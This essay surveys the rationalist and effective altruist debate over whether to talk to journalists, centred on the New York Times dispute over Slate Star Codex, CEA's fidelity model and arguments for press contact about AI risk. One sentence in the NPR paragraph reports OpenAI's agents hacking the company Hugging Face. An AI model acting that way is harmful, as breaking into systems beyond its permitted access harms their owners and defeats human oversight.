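# Whether to talk to journalists: the debate among rationalists and AI safety researchers

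## Where the wariness came from, and the New York Times dispute

"Don't talk to journalists" is informal advice that many people in the rationalist, effective altruist and AI safety communities give one another. The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a forum built on the essays of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Slate Star Codex, a blog by a psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander. Many rationalists worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. The two communities overlap. In a reader survey Alexander ran before mid-2020, about 13% of respondents, some 1,600 people, called themselves effective altruists. Many AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing harm, belong to one or both communities.

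No organisation enforces the advice not to talk to journalists on everyone, and people mean at least three things by it. Some mean that one should never give interviews. Others would talk, but only to reporters they have reason to trust. The mildest version permits an interview with almost any reporter, provided the source prepares first. People easily switch between these versions. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, told Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, that people in his social circles said not to talk to journalists. He then corrected himself, saying that when he mentioned meeting Metz, some of them had told him that talking to journalists made sense but that Metz was the one to avoid.

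Preparing to talk to a journalist begins with the terms of the conversation. "On the record" means that the journalist may quote the source by name, and it is the default unless both sides agree otherwise beforehand. "On background" means that the journalist may use what the source says but must attribute it to an unnamed person, using a description they have both agreed on. "Off the record" means that the journalist may not publish what the source says, but may get the same information from somebody else. Reporters use these terms differently, so a careful source spells out what each one means before saying anything of substance. None of the terms limits what a reporter finds out independently, and the best-known dispute between rationalists and the press was over a fact the reporter had found that way.

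### Coverage before 2020

The wariness predates that dispute by almost twelve years. On 14 October 2008, according to the LessWrong discussion thread *Seq Rerun Why Does Power Corrupt*, Yudkowsky published a post about the evolutionary reasons why power corrupts people. In it he described the first article a reporter wrote about him as a "hatchet job" that had blindsided him. He had known that such articles existed but had assumed that they took malice, and it had not occurred to him that someone might write one "just because it was a cliche", as an easy way to fill a few column inches. He concluded that journalism is unchecked power, since the reporter can present one side and the subject can do nothing about it, and that its standards are far below those of science.

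Yudkowsky's account of how an article about himself felt would not persuade a sceptic of much, but it circulated. In a LessWrong argument over a post that several readers had taken as support for terrorism, one member quoted the account at length as a reason to fear what a reporter might do with the post. Another member answered "Pretty much, yeah" when asked whether the risk of bad publicity was really insignificant.

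In 2012 the New York Observer ran "Faith, Hope, and Singularity", a feature on New York's futurists with much attention to their sex lives. A LessWrong member who knew the groups in Toronto and Waterloo posted a link, said the article did not match his experience, and asked what others thought. Yudkowsky removed the link. He called the piece tabloid reporting and said the site's policy was not to reward trolling, by reporters or anyone else, with publicity or search ranking. He also told the poster he could restore the link, and the poster did, with a tag telling search engines to ignore it.

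The members disagreed about whether the article was bad. In the comments on *Article About LW Faith Hope and Singularity*, one called it "exceptionally nice for a hit piece", and another was struck that almost nothing in it was false. A reader who knew the British groups said it was wrong about them, and that its account of Berkeley was roughly what he would expect from a tabloid. Others were angrier. One said that a serious newspaper had covered him three times and had got most of the information wrong or made it up. Another complained that the Observer's reporter had come to a private party that had been announced on a semi-public mailing list, and had talked to guests without telling them she was a journalist. If that is accurate, none of the three versions of the advice would have protected the guests, because they did not know they were giving interviews. The coverage also had at least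 one benefit, since another commenter had seen in the site's welcome thread that somebody had joined LessWrong after finding the article interesting.

### The blog comes down

In June 2020 Metz was working on an article about Slate Star Codex. Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had described it as a "mostly positive piece" about the blog as a gathering place for people in tech, and about how early it had been on some aspects of the coronavirus. Alexander thought the article would probably have been very nice. But Metz had worked out Alexander's surname and intended to print it. Alexander called this doxxing, which means publishing someone's identity or private details against their wishes. Whether the word fits is part of the dispute, because Alexander admitted in the same post that he had hidden his surname imperfectly.

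Alexander gave his reasons most fully the following year, in *Statement on New York Times Article*. He explained that a patient who can read a psychiatrist's daily thoughts will form too personal a relationship with him, which interferes with care. He said that mentors and other psychiatrists had given him the same advice. He also feared for his safety, having heard stories of people stalked or attacked after their online identities became public.

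When the Times would not agree to leave out his surname, he deleted the blog and put up a single post explaining why. By his count, 513,000 people read it, and hundreds or perhaps thousands cancelled their subscriptions to the paper. Supporters organised a petition asking only that the Times respect his wish not to have his real name revealed. Its early signatories included the investor Paul Graham and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Sarah Haider and the essayist Tanner Greer had started their own petition and merged it with this one.

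The Times did not publish its article that summer. Alexander left his job to keep his employer and colleagues out of the affair, and took steps to improve his security. In January 2021 he began blogging again, under his real name, on a new site, Astral Codex Ten. His first post there was conciliatory. He guessed that the Times had wanted to write "a fairly boring article" and had run into a guideline about real names, and that its staff had not expected him to care so much about anonymity.

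The article appeared on Saturday 13 February 2021 under the title "Silicon Valley's Safe Space". Metz called the blog's style "erudite, funny, strange and astoundingly verbose" and quoted the economist David Friedman, a regular commenter, on the civility of its discussions and the range of people who took part. In the next paragraph he added that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists." He presented the blog as a window into the psyche of Silicon Valley, whose decisions affect millions of people. In *A grand anticlimax*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021), who already knew Metz from his reporting on quantum computing, took the article's thesis to be that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Aaronson said he would still talk to journalists, but he reconsidered that promise within days in a post now in his blog's *Archive for February, 2021*.

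### The passage on Charles Murray

The sharpest argument was over two sentences. In the first, Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and identified Murray as the man who proposed a link between race and IQ in *The Bell Curve*. In the second, he wrote that in a different post Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people."

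Alexander reprinted the first post's relevant paragraph, which is about poverty. He had been sorting views about the poor into quadrants and wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of in his own quadrant. Neither of them "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", but both doubted that anyone could teach a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker to code. Murray's answer was a guaranteed basic income, and Alexander wrote, "I guess that's mine too." Alexander objected that the Times had set this agreement about poverty beside a remark in which he had only reported Murray's views on race, implying that he shared those views, which he called offensive. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* made the same complaint about the juxtaposition.

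Davis put the objection to Metz in 2024 and called the passage guilt by association. Metz accepted that a writer can cite someone on one point without sharing his other opinions, then said, "It's also true that what I wrote was true." He argued that race and intelligence came up often in the community, and often with Alexander himself, and that the article rested on a great deal of unpublished reporting.

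Each of the two sentences is accurate on its own. Alexander did align himself with Murray about something, and he did describe what Murray believes. But together the sentences lead a reader to a conclusion that neither post supports. The cited paragraph concerns class and does not mention race, though it does touch on heredity, so Alexander's word "unrelated" is a little too strong. Metz's appeal to unpublished reporting doesn't fix the problem, because if he had better evidence of what Alexander thought about race, he should have printed it.

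Some people who know the blog well have defended the overall picture Metz's article gave. The philosopher David Thorstad later wrote a critical survey of Alexander's engagement with claims about genetic differences between races. When someone linked it on the EA Forum, one commenter, a longtime reader who had gradually soured on Alexander over this subject, argued that the Times article had not misled anyone. In the commenter's reading, the article gave the impression that Alexander was very sceptical of feminism and social justice, that his followers included white nationalists, and that he was sympathetic to hereditarian views on race and intelligence. The commenter believed all three were true and thought the community had called the piece a smear before checking. Others in the thread thought Thorstad had quoted unfairly, for instance by treating a comic list of cabinet appointments, with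 Murray as "welfare czar", as a sincere endorsement. The commenter who defended the article's accuracy left open whether Metz had created the impression by fair means. That question matters to someone deciding whether to give an interview, because an article can be roughly accurate about a community and still misuse its members' words.

Several other passages drew similar complaints. Metz reported that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort. Alexander answered that the 2014 post was about one specific group, whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that he had crossed out the sentence by 2017 at the latest and added a request that people stop taking it out of context. The case of Kelsey Piper is more instructive for would-be sources, because Piper is a journalist herself. Metz wrote that she felt discussing both critics and supporters "could be unfair"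 and wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told Davis that she had criticised the habit of presenting opposing opinions and doing nothing more. The question was whether the blog led readers into right-wing extremism, and she had suggested ways to check, starting with its annual reader survey. Metz said that he had gone over everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards. If so, even a journalist who knew the rules and had a chance to correct the copy ended up with a paraphrase she rejected.

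### Whether to print the name

Metz defended using the surname by arguing that once somebody is worth writing about, a newspaper withholds facts only for a very good reason, such as protecting a source in a war zone or in real danger. The question would not arise for a random man in the street, who is not worth an article, but Alexander was influential; by 2024 even OpenAI's reply to a lawsuit from Elon Musk mentioned his blog. The Times had discussed the case many times and decided that it did not qualify for an exception. Metz said of the ethics of psychiatry, "that's his issue, not mine". He also considered the name obvious, since he had found it in less than five minutes, and thought that a newspaper that leaves out obvious things stops serving its purpose.

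The main dispute in the comments under Davis's interview was over the five minutes. One reader supported Metz, arguing that newspapers routinely give full names and that anyone who read about a mysterious blogger and then identified him with two searches would think less of the paper. Another pointed out that it was easy to find the surname from the blog, but a patient would start with the surname, and finding the blog that way was harder. An article in the Times would make the second search as easy as the first. Alexander had described exactly this harm, and Metz's argument does not address it.

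This doesn't mean the Times broke its own rules. Reason magazine thought the paper was inconsistent, since it had recently granted anonymity in roughly similar cases. Will Wilkinson, a writer who had known the rationalist scene from its beginnings and had written for the Times, thought the paper and journalists generally were confused about when to honour such requests, and admitted that he didn't know what the right rule would be. But he was sure that Metz had set out to do a normal piece of journalism under the anonymity policy as he understood it, and that Alexander had panicked.

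### Malice or framing

In January Alexander had blamed a guideline, but by February he believed that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest. He said that people "in the know" had warned him to expect it. He asked readers to leave Metz alone because he suspected that Metz's superiors had pressed him into writing the piece.

Elizabeth Spiers dismissed this idea in *My New Band Is*. She is a former editor-in-chief of the New York Observer, which had run the 2012 feature, and subscribed to Alexander's new blog. She argued that only people inside a very small bubble could think the Times cared enough about a blogger to punish him, and that the reporter was probably working on six other stories. She wrote that a negative piece is not automatically a "hit piece", and that in 17 years in journalism she had seen an editor commission a deliberately negative item only once,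 for celebrity gossip at a tabloid. She thought people new to press coverage tend to notice only the parts they dislike and attribute them to bad faith. She granted that the article missed the blog's depth, but blamed its length, saying that short pieces oversimplify.

Wilkinson explained the change from a friendly article to a hostile one differently. In Wilkinson's account, Metz had tried to write something ordinary and thousands of strangers had responded with anger, so it would be odd if he did not use his eventual article to examine what had happened to him and why. The technology column *Weekend reading*, which recommended Wilkinson's essay "Grey Lady Steel Man", was milder still. Its writer agreed with two of the article's prominent critics but did not think they contradicted the Times as much as they supposed.

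Greer (2021), in *The Framers and the Framed*, took a position in between. An organiser of the petition, he agreed with the rationalists that printing the name was wrong and that the article misrepresented its subject, but he disagreed with them about motive and called the talk of hit jobs "silly and conspiratorial". His own explanation was that journalists have to simplify twice, first in choosing where to look and whom to ask, and again in fitting what they have learned into a small space. The result is a frame, which every story needs, but trouble starts when a reporter forces a frame from elsewhere onto a group he barely knows. Greer thought the Times especially prone to this, and quoted a former editor there who recalled reporters mapping out the "narrative" for their beats up to a year ahead and then finding stories to match.

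The evidence favours Greer's account over Alexander's. Alexander's retaliation theory rests on warnings from unnamed people, and a reporter with the wrong frame could have produced the article's faults without wishing any harm. Greer's account also closely matches what Yudkowsky described in 2008, a hatchet job written out of cliché. If malice were the problem, sources could protect themselves by avoiding hostile reporters. But a reporter with the wrong frame may sincerely want to be fair, as Metz seems to have, so a source who wants to vet him has to find out how well he already understands the subject.

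The New Yorker had meanwhile shown that a critical article need not cause an uproar. On 9 July 2020, less than three weeks after the blog came down, it published a long piece by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, who had until recently written for the Times's magazine. He called the idea of a plot against a niche blogger "ludicrous" and sharply criticized Alexander's allies in Silicon Valley for treating him as a martyr. De Marco (2020) reported in *Scooped* that reactions were mostly positive among the blog's readers on Reddit and more mixed on the technology forum Hacker News. Friedman called the piece "long, perceptive, reasonably fair" in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*. Greer remembered a muted response and took it as proof that the community's expectations of the press were not crazy. Metz told Davis that he did not think the New Yorker had been fair to his own point of view.

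The comparison is suggestive, but the articles differed in more than their writers' skill. Lewis-Kraus had far more space, and he left out the surname, the sole cause of the dispute. Nobody knows how readers would have received his piece if he had printed the name.

### After 2021

The dispute became the standard example behind the advice, though people drew different lessons from it. Davis thought meeting Metz was worth the risk. In the comments, one person who had spoken to Metz in 2020 said that talking to him was not dangerous, just "frustrating and pointless". Another was angry with Davis, arguing that every conversation taught Metz how to write more damaging articles about AI safety, and that people had good reason for trying to coordinate on silence. On that view, an interview harms everyone else in the community, so the choice to give one isn't private.

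In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors and its most famous adherent, and the press turned its attention to the movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and the EA Forum, had argued since 2017 for spreading ideas through channels that keep their nuance. It now advised the organisers of EA groups to decline interviews for some weeks. This was the strictest version of the advice, but it was temporary, and CEA gave it to organisers, whom a reporter could easily take for spokespeople.

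## The case for declining interviews

People decline interviews for different reasons, most of which would not justify turning down every reporter. Some want to protect themselves. Others object to the terms reporters work on, expect the press to garble their ideas, or don't want to help a journalist whose work they think does harm.

### Protecting oneself

Days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, JackM (2022), in *What to do if a reporter contacts you about FTX?*, wrote on the EA Forum that he planned to ignore a reporter's message, and asked how people should handle such requests. Yudkowsky replied that "Rule 1 is don't talk to reporters". He made an exception for a reporter you know, if you also know their coverage has been accurate and fair on subjects you understand well. This condition guards against what the novelist Michael Crichton called Gell-Mann amnesia, which is noticing that the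 news is wrong about a subject you know and then trusting it about everything else.

When a request seems important, Yudkowsky offers to answer questions off the record. He has said that only one reporter, a Pulitzer Prize winner, had ever accepted, and he concluded that the rest were not interested in knowledge. But a reporter on a deadline may decline because they need something to print, even if they want to understand the subject.

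Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, made a fuller case that December in a comment under Arepo's *Revisiting EA's media policy* (2022), an EA Forum post that criticized CEA's caution. He called "don't talk to journalists" a healthy community norm, like "don't smoke", though his full advice was "don't, unless you are willing to put a lot of effort into this". He wanted people to expect that an interview might hurt them, and perhaps those around them, but he did not want a movement in which only approved leaders spoke to the press. He wrote that almost everyone he knew who had given interviews about the community in the previous ten years regretted it, because journalists had twisted their words and left them no way to object.

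Other members answered with their own experiences. One recalled a journalist who told a Seattle group in 2014 or 2015 that she was writing about young philanthropists, then published an article on how awful they were for caring about poverty abroad instead of the opera. The article quoted the member's answer to a question she found ridiculous, and she thought the quote made her sound like an idiot. But two readers of the article thought EA had come across reasonably well.

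Sebastian Schwiecker, who founded the German donation organisation Effektiv Spenden, had spoken to all of the roughly 20 to 30 journalists who approached him in three years. He reported only good experiences, including with television and radio. He never asked to go off the record. He usually asked to see drafts so that he could correct factual errors, but didn't insist. He warned that his case might be special because he talked mostly about giving to present-day causes, in countries where few people had heard of EA.

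Habryka granted that he might have heard more about the bad cases than the good ones. This seems likely, because people are more apt to tell their friends about a grievance against a reporter than about an interview that went as expected. Yudkowsky wrote in the same thread that only someone with long and successful experience of unfriendly media was qualified to give advice, a standard that would make the bias worse. A reader replied that it would exclude people who had good experiences with journalists and who might be doing something right.

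Yudkowsky's exception also has a gap, because a reporter's accuracy on one beat is weak evidence of how he will treat a subculture. When Slate Star Codex came down, Aaronson wrote in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* that he had previously known and trusted Metz from his reporting on quantum computing. That is Aaronson's own field, so Metz seems to have met Yudkowsky's standard, but the article still dismayed Aaronson.

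How seriously to take the risk depends on what a person has to lose. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Talking to journalists* that a small chance of a hostile article might rule out an interview for someone else but did not trouble her much. She reasoned that a journalist could lie about her with or without an interview, and that she would say so publicly if one did. She added that she might feel differently if she had information she really needed to hide. Alexander, who had patients to consider, had such information. Self-protection is therefore a reason for some people to refuse every interview, but not a reason for everyone to do so.

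### Unfair terms

Nathan Young, who writes on both forums, had talked to journalists about ten times when he objected, in an October 2024 LessWrong post, to being on the record by default. He would ask a friend's permission before repeating their remark on Twitter, yet a reporter may publish a stranger's remark to hundreds of thousands of people without asking. He therefore starts by asking to keep the whole conversation off the record and approve specific quotes afterward. He nearly always approves some, but wants a veto over anything that appears beside his name. Some reporters he respects have refused these terms.

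He also vaguely remembered journalists mangling his quotes twice, and several articles with misleading headlines. So he now asks reporters to take responsibility for their headlines. Of the two he had asked, one agreed and got a quote, and the other refused and got none.

Young's broader complaint was that reporters check whether each sentence is true but not whether the article gives readers an accurate picture. His example was coverage of SpaceX destroying bird habitats, which in his view never mentions that the journalists' own cats have probably killed more birds. The New York Times passage on Charles Murray had the same fault.

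Commenters replied that journalists' first duty is to readers, not to the people they interview. One thought that reporters who checked every quote with its source could no longer reveal much about powerful organisations. Under Young's standard, this commenter said, Kelsey Piper could not have published her conversation with Bankman-Fried after FTX collapsed. Another argued that important revelations come from insiders who want to expose a problem, not from people misspeaking in interviews, and that reporters have good reason to represent such insiders accurately.

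The two sides seem to have different sources in mind. A reporter loses very little by letting academics check their quotes in an article about their research, but would lose the story by letting the head of a failed exchange do the same. AI safety researchers can be either kind of source, because some work at the companies whose conduct the public has most reason to want examined.

A more practical objection to the demand about headlines was that reporters at many outlets don't write their own, so they can't honestly promise anything about them. One commenter doubted that the New York Times would accept fewer clicks in return for interviews with LessWrong members. Young thought reporters had more influence over headlines when they really cared. Another commenter pointed out that a source who only wants to avoid misrepresentation doesn't need to care why a reporter can't make the promise.

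Young's case is for negotiating terms with journalists and declining the interview if they don't agree. He gives interviews when he gets his terms, and he believes journalists would offer better terms if more sources asked for them.

### Distorted ideas

A reporter can be honest, accept every condition and still get an idea wrong, because the article has no room to explain it properly. *The fidelity model of spreading ideas* (Vaughan, 2017) explains CEA's scepticism about the mass media on these grounds. Vaughan contrasts the children's game of telephone, in which a message gets garbled as players whisper it along a line, with forwarding an email, which keeps the message intact. Vaughan calls the degree to which the original survives "fidelity", and ranks ways of spreading ideas by it.

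On this account, low fidelity is a particular problem for EA because EA consists of many connected ideas with qualifications attached. The qualifications get lost in a channel with little room, and the audience learns something that resembles EA but differs from it. Vaughan's example is earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. Whether someone should do it depends partly on who would otherwise fill the job and what else the person is good at. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, needed 15 pages of an academic journal to explain it. When he and others took a simpler version to the press, the headlines included "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

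Vaughan places a channel on the scale by asking how many ideas it can carry, how much detail it allows, whether people in that setting are open to changing their minds, and whether the speaker can adjust the message over time. A heated political argument on Twitter fails on all four counts, and a long in-person conversation does well on all of them. A commenter under Arepo's post described a friend who came to respect his views on altruism after they discussed the philosophy almost every night for about three months. The commenter was confident that a less personal introduction would have left the friend resentful.

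Vaughan argues that a garbled message can be worse than none, using a model of movement growth by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that separates how much people know about EA from how favourably they feel towards it. Publicity that spreads awareness without goodwill may attract some people immediately but reduce the number who might ever join. This matters most if many people would like EA once they understood it, as Vaughan assumes. Vaughan also worried, less confidently, that the ideas would weaken as they spread, until people called any cause with some evidence behind it "high-impact". CEA therefore shifted its effort from the mass media to books, podcasts, academic work and in-person meetings.

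Unlike the complaints about hostile or careless reporters, the fidelity argument applies to good reporters too. It counts against short formats but may not rule out a two-hour podcast or a long magazine article. The model's author later acknowledged in a forum comment that some misunderstandings do less harm than others, and that effective giving is a fairly low-risk idea to spread.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) considers interviews very risky for anyone without training and practice, though its standing guidance doesn't tell people to refuse them. It advises people not to give an interview on the spot, for instance to a reporter they meet at a party, but to offer to talk another time. Before agreeing, CEA says, they should find out what the reporter has written, what angle the story will take and who else is taking part. They should then choose one to three points to get across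 and rehearse them, because an interview feels like a private chat but is closer to a recorded speech before a large audience. CEA offers mock interviews for practice. A commenter added that people should never say EA isn't a cult, because the reporter may print exactly that.

CEA also tells most people not to rely on going off the record, and to assume that a reporter may quote anything they say before, during or after the interview. Young does ask to be off the record, but he talks as if he were on the record until he trusts the reporter.

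### Arepo and Todd on CEA's caution

By late 2022 CEA had followed the fidelity model for five years, and Arepo offered four criticisms of it. The first was that it rested on anecdotes. CEA had not compared the value of a few people following EA's recommendations almost exactly with the value of many people following them roughly. Arepo pointed to the animal rights movement, which Arepo thought had done animals a lot of good even though it had taken up the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments in altered form.

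Arepo also argued that if a movement persuades its friends not to talk to reporters, its critics will do most of the talking, citing among other evidence an Economist article that ended sourly after an EA hostel turned its reporter away. Arepo thought the model treated EA as a finished doctrine that outsiders could only corrupt. Public critics seldom seemed to have the facts wrong; they disliked the ideas or the way EAs applied them, and some critics might have improved them. Finally, keeping most members quiet focused attention on a few people, chiefly MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Toby Ord, so damage to one person's reputation also damaged the movement's. Bankman-Fried had been one of the few EAs whom others encouraged to deal with the media.

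*Why we're getting the fidelity model wrong*, an EA Forum post by an experienced social media campaigner, accepts Vaughan's premises but supports Arepo's worry that if a movement stays silent, other people will spread poorer versions of its ideas. The writer was thinking of social media, where an organisation can choose its own words, and was more sympathetic to Vaughan's doubts about the mass media.

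Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, replied to Arepo that, as he understood it, CEA had kept press contact low from about 2017 to 2019 but had become much more favourable to coverage from 2020. He suspected that MacAskill's book publicity campaign in the summer of 2022 had made things worse when FTX failed, because EA was fresh in journalists' minds. Arepo thought the same facts supported steadier coverage, because readers would have been less likely to know EA only through MacAskill and Bankman-Fried if the press had been writing about many parts of it for years.

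Todd wrote that most people had heard of EA through the media, but most surveys he had seen showed that only about 5% had joined that way. He suggested that a movement with a small media footprint could "maybe" get 95% of the recruits with only 20% of the "haters". The 95% comes from the surveys, which rely on people remembering correctly how they joined, while the 20% is a guess.

Arepo answered that advertising also irritates most of the people who see it and wins over a few, yet nobody concludes that a firm would sell as much without it. People are also poor judges of what influenced them, so the surveys may miss an article that prepared someone to listen to a friend. Arepo asked whether haters had ever impeded EA's work, other than by producing bad press. These are fair objections. Todd's figures also count only recruits, so an organisation that wants to change a law would need a different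 measure.

His point about shared reputation doesn't depend on the numbers. Coverage affects how people see the whole movement, so one person's bad interview hurts everyone in it. Suppose a reporter approaches twenty members and each decides alone. Even if nineteen judge the story too risky, the interview happens if the most optimistic member agrees to it. Todd suggested that people hold back if a significant number of others think the coverage would be bad, and that a media team give quick advice. In theory this blocks only the worst interviews, but in a community this wary it could block many, and the movement's critics wouldn't be bound by it.

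### Refusing to reward bad practice

Aaronson gave Metz many hours for the New York Times article, taking calls while at the playground with his children, suggesting people to interview and urging them to agree. A few of them were livid that he had passed on their email addresses. He did not think the article was unfair to him, but he listed fourteen objections to it and wrote that he had told Metz the side of each issue that the article left out. He had no idea what he should have done differently. One commenter advised giving a reporter one or two quotes at most, so that the reporter has nothing to pick from. CEA's advice to prepare one to three points would have the same effect.

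On 13 February 2021, Aaronson still planned to keep talking to journalists, including Metz. One reader compared him to a farmer who barely survives a snakebite and vows to hug every snake. Others recommended tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then treating the other side as it last treated you. Aaronson replied that he wanted to stay open and cooperative for as long as he could bear the consequences, so that if cooperation broke down, it wouldn't be his fault.

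Two days later, in *On standing up sans backbone*, Aaronson announced that his readers had changed his mind. He now thought that working with Metz again, even on an article about quantum computing, would reward journalism that was making the world worse, and that others would see it as a reward. Before reconsidering, he would want to know what part the editors had played. He also wanted to know why the article left out the rationalists' early warnings about the coronavirus.

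The best reply came from a commenter under that post, who thought Aaronson's quotes had on balance helped Alexander. Metz would probably have written the article anyway, and it would have been no better if he had heard only from the blog's enemies. Reporters will also write about quantum computing whether or not Aaronson helps them, so their readers gain when he does. But the commenter also advised Aaronson to stop being a source for any journalist he believed had shown bad faith.

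Tit for tat works when the other side will want your cooperation again and will notice if you withhold it. A large newspaper can usually find another expert, so one person's refusal has little effect, and a boycott big enough to matter would need many people to agree on who had misbehaved. Some readers wanted Aaronson to shun the whole New York Times, since otherwise a reporter could always blame his editors. But refusing every reporter gives none of them a reason to behave better, because even good work won't get them an interview. Aaronson limited his refusal to Metz and said he would continue to talk to other journalists often.

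## The case for talking to the press about AI risk

*Why Talk to Journalists*, a late 2025 post by an AI reporter who writes as utilistrutil, argues that refusing an interview does little harm to a newspaper but may do more to an expert who wants its readers to act. Many people working in AI safety have plans that depend on action by companies, policymakers or the public, and all three can learn from news stories what is wrong and what to do about it. The post points to stories about GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and "AI psychosis", in which chatbot users lose touch with reality. Voters, officials, and OpenAI's investors and employees all read those stories, and the investors and employees could press the company to change its safety practices. A researcher who only needs to convince other researchers has much less reason to care about press coverage.

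Reporters will cover AI whether or not safety researchers talk to them. If the researchers stay silent, utilistrutil argued, the remaining sources are company publicists, people who want AI built as fast as possible, and people like David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI czar, who are happy to plant misleading stories about the safety community. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Sacks blamed the public's dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

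Rationalists and effective altruists also publish so much online that a reporter can write about them without interviewing anybody. One journalist who covers them wrote on the EA Forum that a bad reporter can cherry-pick from this material and a hurried one will get only a fleeting impression, so reporters need a guide through it. Arepo thought the Economist article suffered in this way after the EA hostel turned its reporter away, because its last paragraph seemed to stand in for a proper look at what the residents were doing. But someone running retreats at the hostel had seen no sign that the reporter cared about them, and nobody knows what he would have written if the hostel had let him in.

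The post also makes the bolder claim that sources can steer articles quite easily. It says a single quote is often enough to connect a news story to existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future, when the reporter would have missed the connection or lacked the authority to assert it. Its example is a CNN article about a suicide involving ChatGPT, in which an anonymous former OpenAI employee described the AI companies as "all rushing as fast as they can". The quote widens the story from one death to a whole industry, but it is about haste, and a reader who had never heard of existential risk would not learn about it from the quote.

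The NPR story *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) came closer to what utilistrutil had in mind. It started from two events in the news, a resignation at Anthropic and a hack of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers told NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind.

Employees of AI companies have a further reason to get to know a reporter. Some safety-minded people justify taking such jobs by saying they could blow the whistle if they had to. In practice whistleblowing is very difficult, utilistrutil warned, and harder still for someone who has never called a journalist. The post therefore recommends practising now on something less important.

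### The fear of misquotation

In utilistrutil's view, reporters misquote sources or take their remarks out of context less often than rationalists fear. utilistrutil argues that rationalists give the Metz affair too much weight, and that journalists hate being wrong and try to find several sources. Choosing an experienced reporter who knows the subject should also help, though Aaronson had trusted Metz for this reason.

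The main reply in *Why Talk to Journalists* to the worry about being misquoted is that an interview can still be worth giving, since the rest of what you said may have improved the article. In the post's LessWrong comments, one reader tested this by imagining a program that posts the opposite of whatever you type, and asking whether you could use it and still claim to say only true things. Davis objected that journalists cherry-pick what people tell them but don't invert it. utilistrutil then supposed that the program inverted one statement in ten, and argued that the nine accurate statements could outweigh the false one.

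If a reporter gets nine statements right and one wrong, and all ten matter equally, the source comes out well ahead. If the wrong one matters more than the other nine together, the source would have done better to say nothing. One critic thought this second case plausible because a reporter with a political agenda would distort the points where distortion gained the most relative to the risk of getting caught. In reply, utilistrutil said that reporters mostly want a successful story and fear looking inaccurate, so their mistakes end up where nobody looks closely, such as in a rushed explanation of how a language model works.

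Neither of them had data, and the one-in-ten figure was a supposition. The New York Times article fits the critic's account better on one point, because its most misleading passage was about race, the subject on which it could hurt Alexander most. Every sentence in that passage was true, so a fear of looking inaccurate would not have prevented it. The critic had this kind of distortion in mind, and utilistrutil conceded that coverage of data centres' water use showed it at its worst.

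### Talking without an agenda

*Why Talk to Journalists* opens by listing reasons why sources talk, including gossip, slandering competitors and feeling powerful. An EA Forum commenter called this mindset "Machiavellian" and objected that most people care more about ideals and other people than about status. The commenter also saw nothing puzzling about talking out of a sense of obligation, another reason on the list. utilistrutil replied that some sources do have altruistic motives, and blamed the tone on journalists' cynicism and rationalists' suspicion of journalists. The argument survives the objection because it appeals to what safety researchers want for the world, though it does treat an interview as something to steer.

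Grace doesn't try to steer interviews. She thinks people should talk to journalists as much as possible, listen to the questions and say what they think. If a reporter wants to watch her in some unusual situation, she says yes. As a result, the New Yorker called her "an oversharer" and described her chaotic preparations for a dinner party, coverage she considers accurate and agreeable. She has talked to perhaps hundreds of journalists and can think of about two cases that felt unfair or unfriendly.

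She wondered why her experience differs so much from that of the people around her. Perhaps they have different expectations, and call a summary a lie where she would call it imperfect. Some of them thought a New Yorker article would be better if it covered a technical paper and left out the personal anecdotes, but she thinks that misses the point of such an article. She also minds the risk less than they do. Or she may meet kinder journalists. Reporters who call about her surveys of AI researchers are probably cooperative, though she has also talked to reporters about her dating life and about AI destroying the world. Someone suggested that she is simply likable, and one of her readers thought that open people do well because they don't mind reporters describing their bad sides.

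Another of her theories is that journalists can probably tell when a source sees them as an enemy, and that this may make them more suspicious. If true, this would matter more than her other theories, because advice to be wary would help produce the coverage it is meant to prevent. Her own experience can't show whether it is true, because she has had the same attitude toward journalists from the start. She doesn't recommend her policy to others because she doesn't understand why it works for her. Still, her experience counts against Habryka's impression that almost everyone regrets giving interviews, and she has given far more interviews than most people he could have asked.

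### A call about a new model

Most people will want more protection than Grace does. Suppose a reporter phones a safety researcher about a model released that morning. If she is only an outside expert, utilistrutil advises almost always talking on the record. Her situation is different if she tested the model before its release and knows things the company has not published.

She begins by asking what the article is about and who else the reporter is talking to. Because people use "on background" and "off the record" loosely, utilistrutil recommends asking instead whether the article will name the source, how it will describe them if not, and whether it will quote or paraphrase them. She asks the reporter to paraphrase her and call her "a researcher who tested the model". She waits for him to agree before she says anything else, because a condition she merely announces doesn't bind him.

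The agreement is not legally binding, and only the reporter's concern for his reputation enforces it. If just three people tested the model, her employer will easily work out who talked. "Someone familiar with the matter" would hide her better, but readers would have less reason to believe her. The terms cover only what the reporter publishes, so she has to ask separately if she doesn't want him to tell anyone they spoke. Even if she went off the record, he could publish her information once somebody else confirmed it. He could come back later and ask to use particular sentences, though some publications don't allow the quote approval that Young demands.

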